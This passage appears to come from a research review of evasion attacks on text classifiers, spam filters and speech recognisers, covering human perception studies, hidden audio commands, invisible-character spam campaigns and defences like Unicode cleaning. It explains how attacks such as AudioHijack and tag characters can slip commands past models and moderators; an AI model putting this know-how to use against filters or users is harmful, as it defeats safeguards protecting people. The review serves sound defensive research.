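The results for Voxtral Small also suggest that attacks transfer less often when the output has to be exact. Attacks meant to produce a refusal transferred 65% of the time and those meant to produce a phishing link only 14%, presumably because any refusal counts as a success but a link needs every character right.

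Attackers who have neither the product's weights nor those of a closely related model must rely on the product's responses. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) attacked commercial speech recognition devices under black-box conditions. Chen and colleagues suggest that future attacks on audio-language models could also search for adversarial audio using the model's answers instead of gradients. Until such attacks work well, a company that publishes the weights of a model closely related to its commercial one makes an attack like AudioHijack much easier to prepare.

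## Studies of what people read and hear

An altered text or recording counts as an evasion attack only if people still take the original meaning from it. If someone rewords an abusive comment until readers no longer find it abusive, a moderation service that lets it through has made no mistake. Surveys are slow and cost money, so researchers often check texts with similarity scores and recordings with decibel measurements instead, though both are poor substitutes for asking people.

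### What the scores miss

Two sentences that share most of their words usually get a high similarity score, even when the one different word greatly changes the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". The synonym attack TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and the classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive. The new sentence passed TextFooler's similarity checks, even though it no longer described the film as forgettable.

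The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a perturbation's total energy but not on how that energy is spread over the recording. Suppose a clip is divided into 100 equal parts. A perturbation with an amplitude of 1 in every part (100 × 1² = 100) has the same energy as one with an amplitude of 10 in a single part and 0 in the rest (1 × 10² = 100). Both give the same ratio, but a listener would hear a steady hiss in the first case and a click in the second.

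Carlini and Wagner conceded that decibels might be an imperfect measure, but assumed that nobody would hear a small enough perturbation. In a later test by Qin and colleagues, most listeners heard Carlini and Wagner's perturbations.

In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers with headphones rate how similar 18,000 altered music clips sounded to the originals. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with these ratings. It reached 0.26 when volunteers instead chose which of two altered clips sounded closer to the original, and the best existing measure reached 0.44. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the changes they tested, which included faster playback and shifted pitch. Playing a song slightly faster moves nearly every sample, which greatly lowers the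 ratio even if the song sounds much the same. The ratio may match listeners' judgments more closely when the only change is added noise.

### Synonym attacks held to readers' standards

Morris and colleagues proposed that a successful attack on text must fool the model and also meet whichever of four constraints apply to the situation: keeping the same meaning, using correct grammar, changing few characters, and showing no sign of tampering. For example, a plagiarist needs correct grammar, while someone downloading a pirated document may not mind obvious alterations.

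Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and an older synonym attack, GeneticAttack, which repeatedly combines and mutates its most promising texts. Online workers saw each altered review beside the original, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten workers judged each pair. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4, which meant "agree", but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

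The researchers then asked people about pairs of words and about passages altered under different similarity limits, to find limits that matched human judgement. They settled on a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole passages. They also rejected any swap that introduced an error according to LanguageTool, a free grammar checker. With these limits in place, they ran TextFooler's search against BERT again:

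| Texts | Meaning preserved, before (1–5) | Meaning preserved, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

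Most of the drop in success came from the limit on swapped words. When only that limit was removed, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time. Removing only the grammar check raised success by less than two percentage points. TextFooler evidently owed most of its success to replacing words with ones that weren't really synonyms.

A better search hardly helped. On film-review sentences, under the same strict limits, GeneticAttack's search had a success rate of 12.0%, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, and it needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. BERT was therefore fairly robust to careful synonym swaps, but this comparison did not test misspellings or homoglyphs.

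Even the count of remaining successes may be too high. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) showed that LanguageTool misses ungrammatical verb forms and that the stricter attack exploited this gap. Many of the attack's "synonyms" were the same word with a wrong ending.

### How often readers notice

Morris and colleagues also showed workers single sentences from film reviews and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers flagged 57.0% of TextFooler's sentences and 18.6% of the unaltered ones as altered, so they were right 69.2% of the time. Under the stricter limits, their accuracy fell to 58.8%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

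In a much larger study, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023) surveyed 378 people about nine word-replacement attacks, including TextFooler, using more than 3,000 short film and service reviews. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, never two versions of the same one. They judged each text's sentiment, grammar and clarity, and whether a computer had altered it. Next, they looked for the changed words in four more altered texts, knowing how many there were to find, and then compared those four texts with the originals.

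Readers flagged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones, almost the same rates as in Morris and colleagues' survey. In the texts they flagged, they found 45% of the changed words, or 52% when they knew how many to look for. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave the altered texts an average of only 2.11 for preserving the original meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize that readers disagreed with the official sentiment label on 28.1% of the altered texts. But readers also disagreed with the label on 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

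Agreement also varied widely between attacks. For the BAE and CLARE attacks, readers agreed with the label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence, and "good" and "bad" often fit in the same place. For TextFooler, agreement was 85.9%, not significantly different from unaltered text. TextFooler's swaps thus often damaged a review's meaning without changing whether readers took it as praise or criticism. That would explain why it did badly when Morris and colleagues asked about meaning and well when Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about sentiment.

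In the larger study, Dyrmishi and colleagues appear to have reversed one result when they report that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors. On their questionnaire, a "yes" meant that the text *respected* the rules of grammar. On that reading, people flagged 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought grammatical, as one would expect. In answer to a clearer question, about errors introduced by the attack, readers reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, whereas LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

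### Text altered by language models

More recent attacks also use language models to choose words or rewrite whole sentences. Attacks in which the model only fills gaps have the same problem as BAE and CLARE. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), which replaces and deletes words, did well on automatic scores. But human judges found that only 7% of a sample of its texts kept their meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The sample was unusually hard, since 96% of its texts came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist such attacks.

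Rewriting a whole sentence seems to preserve meaning better. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers compared scientific claims with rewritten versions and found the same meaning in 81.8% of their judgements. The annotators differed widely, with the most lenient seeing a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and the strictest in 32.7%. Annotators of rewritten claims in *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) agreed perfectly on whether a claim was coherent but less well on whether it still said the same thing. A fluent rewrite can shift a claim's emphasis, and people differ on how much of a shift they will accept.

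*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model Llama 3.3 with several hundred people at fooling a classifier that tries to tell true personal stories from invented ones. The model and each person had up to ten attempts at rewriting a story to change the classifier's verdict. Another 349 people then judged whether each version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original.

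Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals on this test, while the human ones did worse. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human attacks and none of Llama's. Among the remaining attacks, Llama made 90.6% of invented stories pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people. It made only 4.2% of true stories pass as invented, compared with 52.2% for people.

A match with a three-sentence summary is a loose test of whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. In one published example, the model's version left out that the writer had collected a niece at around 9 a.m. and that the two had ignored their diets over breakfast. A summary could omit both details, but a police officer checking an alibi would want the time. Simple paraphrasing also accounted for part of the effect. When the prompt didn't mention deception, 35.4% of invented stories still passed as true after one rewrite,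 compared with 53.8% when the model was prompted to fool the classifier.

### Hiding a command in music

In *Hearing Without Noticing?*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) hid spoken commands in music without knowing the weights of the speech recognisers they attacked. They accepted that people would hear the perturbation and tried to stop them from paying attention to it.

To choose the music, their program first calculates masking thresholds, as Schönherr and colleagues did, and then picks the passage that best covers the frequencies of the command. Suppose a command needs 45 decibels at 1,000 hertz and 40 at 3,000 hertz. An electronic track that hides up to 46 and 38 decibels at those frequencies leaves 2 decibels exposed at 3,000 hertz. A soft piano piece that hides up to 30 and 15 decibels leaves 15 and 25 exposed.

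The program then shapes the added sound using a loss with two parts. The first rewards similarity to the spoken command, so that a recogniser will transcribe the command. The second penalises sharp, irregular peaks, because listeners tend to notice a sudden crackle more than smooth noise.

Xu and colleagues played the resulting audio aloud to three voice assistants: Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and the Chinese assistant Doubao. The attack succeeded every time, and it did about as well on sound files sent to five commercial speech recognition services. For comparison, they also tested two earlier attacks through the air. Occam succeeded 77.78% of the time and KENKU 100%, so the new attack improves on KENKU only in what people hear. *KENKU* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) calls its attack "stealthy" in its title, but according to Xu and colleagues, 46% of participants in a study of it could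 identify the hidden commands.

*Hearing Without Noticing?* reports a study with 200 participants in which 55.6% took the new attack's recordings for normal music, which the abstract describes as over 20% better than earlier methods. Only 10.37% detected speech, compared with over 43% for a baseline. These percentages are probably shares of individual judgements, since neither 55.6% nor 10.37% of 200 is a whole number.

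Xu and colleagues conclude that 55.6% of participants "could not distinguish" the attack from ordinary music, which is stronger than what a rating of "normal music" shows. Someone may accept a track as normal and still tell it from the original when both are available. The figure also leaves 44.4% who did not call the recordings normal. The result for speech matters more to an attacker, but even that depends on who is in the room. If each of five people independently had a 10.37% chance of hearing speech, at least one would hear it about 42% of the time:

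$$1-(1-0.1037)^5 \approx 0.42$$

Researchers also disagree about which music works best. Xu and colleagues recommend dense music, but in *CommanderSong* (2018), an earlier attack that hid commands in songs, listeners found soft music the least abnormal. The two studies used different attacks, songs and listeners, so neither result is conclusive.

### How the design of a study changes the answer

People often find fault with unaltered material. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021), listeners rated randomly chosen, unaltered clips abnormal 30% of the time. The useful figure is therefore the difference between how often people flag altered items and how often they flag unaltered ones. A difference of zero means they can't tell the two apart.

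| Attack | Altered items flagged | Unaltered items flagged | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, film-review sentences | 57% | 19% | 38 |
| Nine word-replacement attacks | 60% | 21% | 39 |
| Masked sound, for use as a file (Qin and colleagues) | 23% | 19% | 4 |
| Masked sound, made to survive room echoes (Qin and colleagues) | 83% | 6% | 77 |
| Masked sound (2023 study) | 64% | 18% | 46 |
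| Masked sound, also made more robust (2023 study) | 94% | 18% | 76 |

The 2023 study, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, and Qin and colleagues both found that a perturbation became much easier to hear when it had to survive more than a direct transfer of the file. For *Hearing Without Noticing?*, the gap depends on how often the same listeners would object to the unaltered music. If that rate were 30%, as it was for the random clips in the 2021 study, the gap would be about 14 points, much smaller than for the other attacks designed to work over the air.

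Warning participants also affects the result. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants that a program might have replaced some words, and half of the texts in the first part were altered. Someone skimming reviews at home would presumably be less suspicious.

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning makes people imagine harmful content in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*. Their attack uses layout and styling to let readers pick out a harmful phrase that moderation software misses. With the most effective style, 92% of readers recognised the phrase. In two control surveys with the same warning but only harmless texts, 247 people reported harmful content in about 3% of their judgements. So the warning didn't make them imagine harmful content, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made them look harder.

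They also found that people were poor judges of their own performance. Some participants who said they had recognised a whole phrase could type only a word or two of it, while others who said they had recognised part of a phrase typed all of it.

Knowing the hidden phrase makes it much easier to hear. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) deliberately made the task easier by letting listeners know they were listening for an attack and choose from a list of possible phrases. For five of the six recordings, only one or two of the 25 listeners chose the right phrase. This is good evidence that the phrases were hard to make out, but with 25 people the true rate could still be as high as a quarter. The noise was easier to notice, and 32% of listeners heard something abnormal even in one of the less suspicious recordings.

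Headphones and quiet rooms help people hear faint sounds. In the 2023 study, 64% of the 25 participants used headphones and nearly three-quarters were in their twenties, when hearing is usually good. The results may therefore overstate what people would notice in a café. Even so, the listeners almost never heard any of the words the attacker had planted.

Results also depend on what participants are asked. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. In the listening test in *Dompteur* (2021), people ranked several versions of a recording against a known original. The rankings show which version sounds best, but not whether someone who heard only one version would notice a problem.

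### Imperceptible and easy to overlook

Strictly, "imperceptible" should mean that people comparing the altered and original versions can tell them apart no better than by guessing. Invisible characters and exact homoglyphs meet this standard when both versions look identical in the font used, so no survey is needed to show it. In Ning and colleagues' tests, ultrasonic commands nearly met it at distances beyond about half a metre.

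Qin and colleagues' masked perturbation can be called imperceptible only when it is delivered as a sound file and the listener has no original to compare it with. Most people heard noise in the version made to survive room echoes. Chen and colleagues ran no listening tests, so the claim that AudioHijack is imperceptible remains untested.

*Hearing Without Noticing?* describes an attack that people can hear but often ignore. A single typo, a close synonym or a careful rewrite by a language model is similarly easy to overlook. The accents that VIPER adds to letters are also easy to overlook, as readers can see them but are barely hindered by them. Readers who were looking for alterations flagged more than half of ordinary TextFooler output, so it does not belong in this group.

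## Reports of evasion outside the laboratory

Spammers and scammers have been hiding characters in real emails for more than a decade. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell email security, and some comes from people who received the messages. No public report appears to confirm that a criminal has ever used a hidden command against a speech recognition system.

### Hidden characters in spam and phishing

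Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014) describes a phishing email that used reordering marks to disguise its text. These marks didn't survive in Salman and colleagues' SMS tests, so whether a trick is usable depends on the channel used to send the message. Virus Bulletin added that spam filters already used far more than a message's content.

In a typical extortion email, the sender claims to have a compromising video of the recipient and demands payment in bitcoin. According to *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019), such emails have circulated in a dozen languages since 2018, and the scam is simpler to run than ordinary spam because the sender has no goods to ship and needs no website. A filter therefore can't rely on a suspicious link and has less to check besides the words, so disguising the text is probably more worthwhile.

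In *Block mail w/expression filter*, a thread on the security company Sophos's forum, an administrator posted an email with an invisible character after almost every vowel. The administrator had written several rules to block the word "bitcoin", but none stopped the email, presumably because invisible characters split that word too. The security company LevelBlue found zero-width characters scattered through the words of a similar message.

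Developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, responded to disguised text in spam one disguise at a time. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 7844*, a developer extended the filter's list of look-alike letters to catch a disguised "Viagra" in a subject line, then began adding look-alikes for the rest of the alphabet. In *More possible bitcoin ID obfuscations per comments on users list*, Hardin (2021) added rules for disguised bitcoin addresses after users reported more of them.

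In November 2018, the email security company Avanan noticed many phishing emails with zero-width characters inside a link's web address. Microsoft's Office 365 didn't recognise the altered address as a link, so it didn't check the site's reputation or apply its usual protection against malicious links. Recipients saw an ordinary link that led to a fake login page. Avanan saw attempts against more than 90% of its Office 365 customers. Microsoft had fixed the problem by 9 January 2019, and The Hacker News (2019) reported it that month.

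The 2018 emails got past a program that looks for links, and such a program doesn't need a trained model. An earlier trick, which Avanan named ZeroFont, was closer to an evasion attack. The sender added characters with a font size of zero, which recipients couldn't see, to mislead the part of Office 365 that analysed a message's language.

Later reports describe much the same methods:

- Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) lists soft hyphens and word joiners, another invisible character, among those that attackers used to break up keywords in several campaigns.
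- In January 2025, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the company Cisco, reported a rise during the second half of 2024 in emails containing hidden text. Senders used it to stop software from finding brand names or identifying the language, as well as to evade spam filters.
- Kopriva (2025), in *An unusual "shy z-wasp" phishing*, described an email that combined soft hyphens with zero-width characters. Kopriva (2025), in *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line*, found soft hyphens in both the subject and the body of a message that led to a fake webmail login.
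- Sublime Security's *Body* (2026) is a detection rule for student-loan scams with invisible characters among the digits. Sublime Security's *Callback phishing* (2026) covers emails that use zero-width characters and ask the victim to phone a number.

Few of these reports include counts. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* concludes from more than a year of data that hidden content is far more common in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate email. But Talos also counts irrelevant text that the sender hides with formatting instructions as hidden content, so its finding covers much more than invisible characters.

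### A campaign of millions of emails

Microsoft (2026) gives much better figures for one campaign. Its researchers had been searching emails for tag characters, a block of 128 code points that includes invisible copies of ordinary letters and digits. Attackers can use these to hide instructions to a chatbot. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales also contain tag characters, so the researchers excluded those emoji. Most of the remaining matches were harmless.

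The search found about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages the researchers examined were business loan offers and contained no instructions to a chatbot. The sender had put one invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and fell almost to nothing at weekends. Heavy use of the trick ended after 15 May.

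The hidden characters seem to have achieved little against Microsoft's filter. Other checks, such as those on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. On a day with 2 million messages, the rest could still number up to 20,000. Microsoft doesn't report how many messages reached an inbox or how many recipients lost money, and its figures don't cover other companies' filters.

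The sender also used hundreds of disposable domains and sent the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with a good reputation. Either could have helped the messages get through. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives the same result with or without the invisible characters, which would mean the characters didn't get the emails past that system.

The campaign started before the sender adopted tag characters and continued after the sender dropped them, so it did not depend on them. Nobody outside the operation knows why the sender stopped using them. Tag characters may have made the emails easier to catch, since they are so rare in ordinary mail.

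### Why successful evasion is hard to count

A message that fools every filter and deceives its recipient may never appear in anyone's statistics. Avanan found the 2018 emails because its software checked messages that Office 365 had let through, and Microsoft found the 2026 campaign because it was already looking for that block of characters. A spammer who used a less familiar trick or sent only a few hundred messages could easily have escaped both companies' notice.

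Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have a reason to prefer cases that their products caught. Avanan's account ends by inviting readers to start a trial. Its observations may still be accurate, but its 90% figure is the share of customers who received at least one attempt, so it gives little information about how common such emails were or how many succeeded.

Measuring one trick's effect requires sending the same message with and without it. Avanan did this with a single malicious link to demonstrate the flaw in Office 365. The 2026 campaign doesn't allow this comparison because its domains and volume also changed over time.

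### How scammers and commenters alter words

Collections of real messages show which edits people make, although they too contain only what someone saved. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 262,258 emails that people had reported to a website about bitcoin fraud between May 2017 and January 2022. The finished dataset has 325,580 altered sentences. Scammers altered only 26,591 of them (about 8%), and the researchers altered the rest with VIPER, which replaces characters at random.

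| | Altered by scammers | Altered by VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 26,591 | 298,989 |
| Words altered | 58% | 58% |
| Characters altered | 26% | 20% |
| Different substitute characters | 317 | 525 |
| Average uses of each altered spelling | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Words correct after restoration | 97% | 53% |

The last row shows how well a language model recovered the original words after training on 1% of the sentences in each group, which was under 300 of the scammers' sentences and nearly 3,000 of VIPER's. The scammers' edits were evidently much more repetitive, perhaps because many of the emails came from the same few templates.

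Scammers mainly replaced vowels, often with accented or Greek letters. The share of characters they changed clustered around 8%, 33% and 67%, whereas the share in every VIPER sentence was close to the 20% the researchers had set. The clusters suggest that a few programs or templates produced much of the scammers' text. Scammers may well have used software simpler than the attacks researchers build.

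Scammers most often altered the words "you", "your", "to", "and" and "the", whereas TextFooler skips words like "the". Lee and colleagues infer that scammers avoided changing too many important words so that the message stayed clear. But someone who alters more than half of all words will alter the most common ones most often, even without targeting them.

BitAbuse can't show how common invisible characters were, because the researchers deleted zero-width characters and soft hyphens before counting altered sentences. It covers only bitcoin scam messages that someone noticed and reported. Those messages had presumably reached a mailbox, though some may have been in the spam folder.

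In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected altered words from about 18 million texts, including Reddit posts, tweets, Wikipedia discussions, comments on news sites and search queries. Their program groups words that sound alike and are spelled almost the same, such as "dirty" and "dirrrty", and it found more than 600,000 variants. The paper lists repeated letters, hyphens inside words, capitals that highlight part of a word, symbols in place of letters and spellings that sound the same, but doesn't count how often each occurs.

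Many of these variants probably weren't meant to evade filters. *NoisyHate* (2023) distinguishes spellings meant to avoid a filter, such as "Russ!an", from those meant to catch the eye, such as "brooooooo", or to make a joke, such as "democRAT". A program that compares spellings can't distinguish these purposes from one another or from typing mistakes. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) instead had annotators judge whether the writers of real toxic messages had altered them deliberately to get past moderation. This produced a list of eleven evasion methods.

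Few machine-made misspellings match what people write. Le and colleagues ran three attack programs on more than 3,000 offensive words and searched 34 million news comments for the misspellings they produced. The comments contained 7.1% of TextBugger's misspellings and less than 0.3% of VIPER's and DeepWordBug's, compared with 55.7% of the variants collected from people. A second test, on Reddit, used only five offensive words and counted a spelling if at least 50 people had used it. In that test, 51.6% of TextBugger's misspellings counted, so the size of the gap between machine-made and human misspellings depends on the words and the website.

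Human spellings did limited damage when they were not chosen to fool a particular classifier. Le and colleagues put them at random into 200 toxic comments and sent these to Google's Perspective service. Perspective's precision (presumably the share it identified as toxic, since all the comments were) fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of each comment, and to 0.82 when they altered half. It fell to 0.12 when a program searched for the most damaging edits, using both the human spellings and TextBugger's. This larger drop required testing many versions of a comment, and neither collection contains evidence that scammers or commenters do this.

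### Voice assistants that respond by mistake

Incidents with voice assistants outside the laboratory have involved commands that everyone could hear, or no command at all. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor asked Google's assistant what a Whopper burger was. Google Home speakers near televisions began reading out Wikipedia's article on the burger. Within hours, Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advertisement's recording. This was not an evasion attack, because the speakers had recognized the question correctly, but it showed that one broadcast can set off devices in many homes at once.

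Accidental activations happen when a voice assistant mistakes other speech for its wake word. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television shows to smart speakers and observed up to about one false activation an hour. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues found hundreds of phrases that accidentally triggered assistants, including "election" for "Alexa". Nobody caused these errors on purpose, so they aren't evidence of attacks.

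Accidental activations could make an attack harder to notice. An owner whose smart speaker often lights up for no apparent reason would probably dismiss its response to a hidden command as another false alarm.

### Why attackers might prefer text

One likely reason for the difference between text and sound is that text attacks are easier to carry out, and there is good evidence that they are. The 2026 spammer only had to insert one fixed character into some words, without using a model or a search. Protopopov's best over-the-air perturbation took hours to generate and failed more often than it worked. Ultrasonic attacks are more reliable, but most need special equipment.

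It is also easier to reach many people with text attacks. The loan campaign sent more than two million emails on its busiest days, whereas someone with a laser or an ultrasonic speaker has to be near each victim or have a clear view of the device. This difference explains less about audio attacks that can spread online, such as near-ultrasound in a video or an altered recording like AudioHijack's.

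Criminals also have easier ways to make money than attacking voice assistants. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* cites an analysis of two extortion campaigns that together lasted 60 days, in which 83 bitcoin addresses received about $146,280. The senders only had to frighten people into paying. This doesn't show that anyone considered attacking voice assistants and decided against it.

Spammers may need evasion more than people who attack voice assistants do. Spam has to get past a filter to reach almost any recipient, while a voice assistant often can't do much that a thief would want. This explanation seems plausible, but no study appears to have tested it.

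Part of the difference may also be that attacks on email are easier to detect. Email companies scan every message and can search old ones for a newly discovered trick, as Microsoft did when it followed the loan campaign across three months. A hidden voice command might leave only a brief entry in one person's account history, so the lack of confirmed voice attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for email.

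## Experiments with defences

A defence tends to look best against the attacks its designers had in mind. An adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, distinguish three measures that people easily confuse. A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every change the attacker may make. Running one particular attack tries only some of those changes, so the result can be too high but never too low. A mathematical proof can err in the other direction, because it may fail for an input that is in fact safe:

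$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under one attack}$$

Most experiments with defences measure only accuracy under one attack.

### Cleaning up characters

Sanitization removes or replaces suspicious characters before a classifier receives the text. Suppose a spammer writes "free" with a full-width f, a Cyrillic е as the third letter and a zero-width space before the last letter. A cleaning program can undo this in three steps:

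| Step | Code points | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text as received | 65350, 114, 1077, 8203, 101 | All three changes |
| NFKC normalization | 102, 114, 1077, 8203, 101 | Cyrillic е, zero-width space |
| Look-alike table | 102, 114, 101, 8203, 101 | Zero-width space |
| Removal of invisible characters | 102, 114, 101, 101 | Nothing |

NFKC, one of Unicode's standard normalization forms, replaces characters that Unicode lists as variants of plainer ones, such as the full-width f. The Cyrillic е belongs to another alphabet and the zero-width space has no plainer equivalent, so NFKC changes neither.

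The same steps can damage legitimate text. The Russian word сор, which means "litter", consists entirely of letters with Latin look-alikes, so a look-alike table turns it into "cop". Standard Persian spelling puts an invisible character called a zero-width non-joiner inside words such as "mi-khāham" ("I want"), and deleting it joins the two parts. Deleting the invisible joiners in many family emoji splits them into separate figures. Deleting tag characters turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. Even NFKC on its own changes 10² to 102.

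A website can limit the harm by cleaning only the copy that goes to the classifier and showing readers the original. Narrower rules also help. Khan and P tested the classifier Laya with one cleaning program that replaced Cyrillic look-alikes only inside Latin-script words, so it left ordinary Russian unchanged. But a spammer could get round that rule by writing a whole word in Cyrillic look-alikes.

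In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026), Shill and Nandi measured how well cleaning text restores detectors' performance. They tested nine detectors of machine-written text, each set to flag about 1% of unaltered human documents. They altered both human and machine-written documents, because people's own writing can also pick up invisible characters. One detector, which scores how predictable a text is to a language model, flagged 98.5% of the human documents after zero-width characters were added, and 1.0% after cleaning.

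Cleaning restored, byte for byte, 97% of the documents containing zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had changed characters that were already in the original.

Homoglyphs were harder to undo. The researchers restored only 31% of those documents exactly, because their table of 47 look-alike characters lacked one Cyrillic letter that resembles a capital I. The remaining differences had little effect on the detectors, which caught 86% to 104% as many machine-written documents as before the attack.

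A larger table, Unicode's own list of 1,861 look-alikes for basic Latin characters, repaired more of the altered letters but did worse overall. It rewrote 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the small table. For example, it replaced look-alikes of capital I with a lower-case l. It also caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more human-written documents.

The small table did well partly because it covered nearly all the characters this particular attack used. An attacker who knew the table could choose others. Khan and P's experiment suggests how much that matters. They wrote one cleaning program while looking at only a few kinds of attack, and a broader one with the full list in mind. On average, twelve Unicode edits outside those few kinds made 34.9% of Laya's correct answers wrong without cleaning, 23.7% with the narrow program and 1.5% with the broad one. Neither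 program lowered Laya's accuracy on unaltered texts.

Cleaning can't undo a synonym swap, because every character in the new word is legitimate. In Shill and Nandi's tests, such swaps reduced the share of machine-written documents caught by the detector Binoculars from 74% to 30%, and cleaning restored none of the documents.

### Reading text as an image

A program can draw the text as it would appear on a screen and have a model read the picture, instead of repairing code points. Zero-width characters then disappear, an exact homoglyph produces the same pixels as the letter it imitates, and reordered letters appear in the order a reader sees. Russian, Persian and emoji stay intact because the program deletes nothing. This defence needs an extra model, which has to handle every script and font.

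*Text Processing Like Humans Do* tested a defence based on how characters look. The researchers drew each character as a 24-by-24-pixel picture and gave the classifier the 576 brightness values. An "a" and an "á" then have similar values, whereas an ordinary model may never learn that they look alike.

The pictures alone slightly worsened part-of-speech labelling. They helped once the researchers also trained the model on text with a fifth of its characters replaced by look-alikes. With half of the characters in the test text replaced, the combination raised the score by about 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for the training alone.

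A simple rule that replaced each unusual character with the standard one it most resembled almost completely undid added accents. The rule worked less well when the substituted characters looked less like the originals. In one abusive comment, such substitutions cut the combined toxicity rating from 3.29 to 0.82. The rule raised it only to 1.69, while the pictures and training together raised it to 3.16.

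If a defence reads whole messages as images, attackers can target the image reader instead. In Boucher and colleagues' test, a few small accent marks could fool it. This test is more informative than one with old homoglyphs because the attack targeted the defended system directly.

### Correcting misspellings

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" are identical inputs. It uses this input and the surrounding words to predict the word the writer meant.

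The recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For words outside it, the researchers tried passing the word on unchanged, using a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing the word with "a". The table shows BERT's accuracy on short film reviews when an attacker could add, drop, swap or replace letters inside longer words.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
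|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

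Replacing unknown words with "a" worked best as a defence, even though it got 10.6% of words wrong in a separate spelling-correction test, compared with 6.9% for the version with two recognisers. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by counting how many different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling one word, since each one is another chance to mislead the classifier. BERT's defences produced about 30 different outputs per 100 misspellings when unknown words passed through unchanged, 15 with the second recogniser and 11 with "a".

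The method can damage unusual words. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, replacing unknown words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84%, because it removed correctly spelled names.

When limited to one edit, the attack tried every permitted change on the defended system, but it couldn't alter the first or last letter of a word, or any word shorter than four letters.

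Jones and colleagues then allowed one typo inside every word. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" then has more than 431 million versions. A limited search cut the average accuracy of BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector across six tasks from 78.2% to 35.3%. Its true robust accuracy is probably much lower.

### Giving similar words the same code

Jones and colleagues' own defence, robust encodings, sorts the 100,000 most common words into groups. It replaces each word, and every typo of it, with a single code for its group, without trying to recover the right word.

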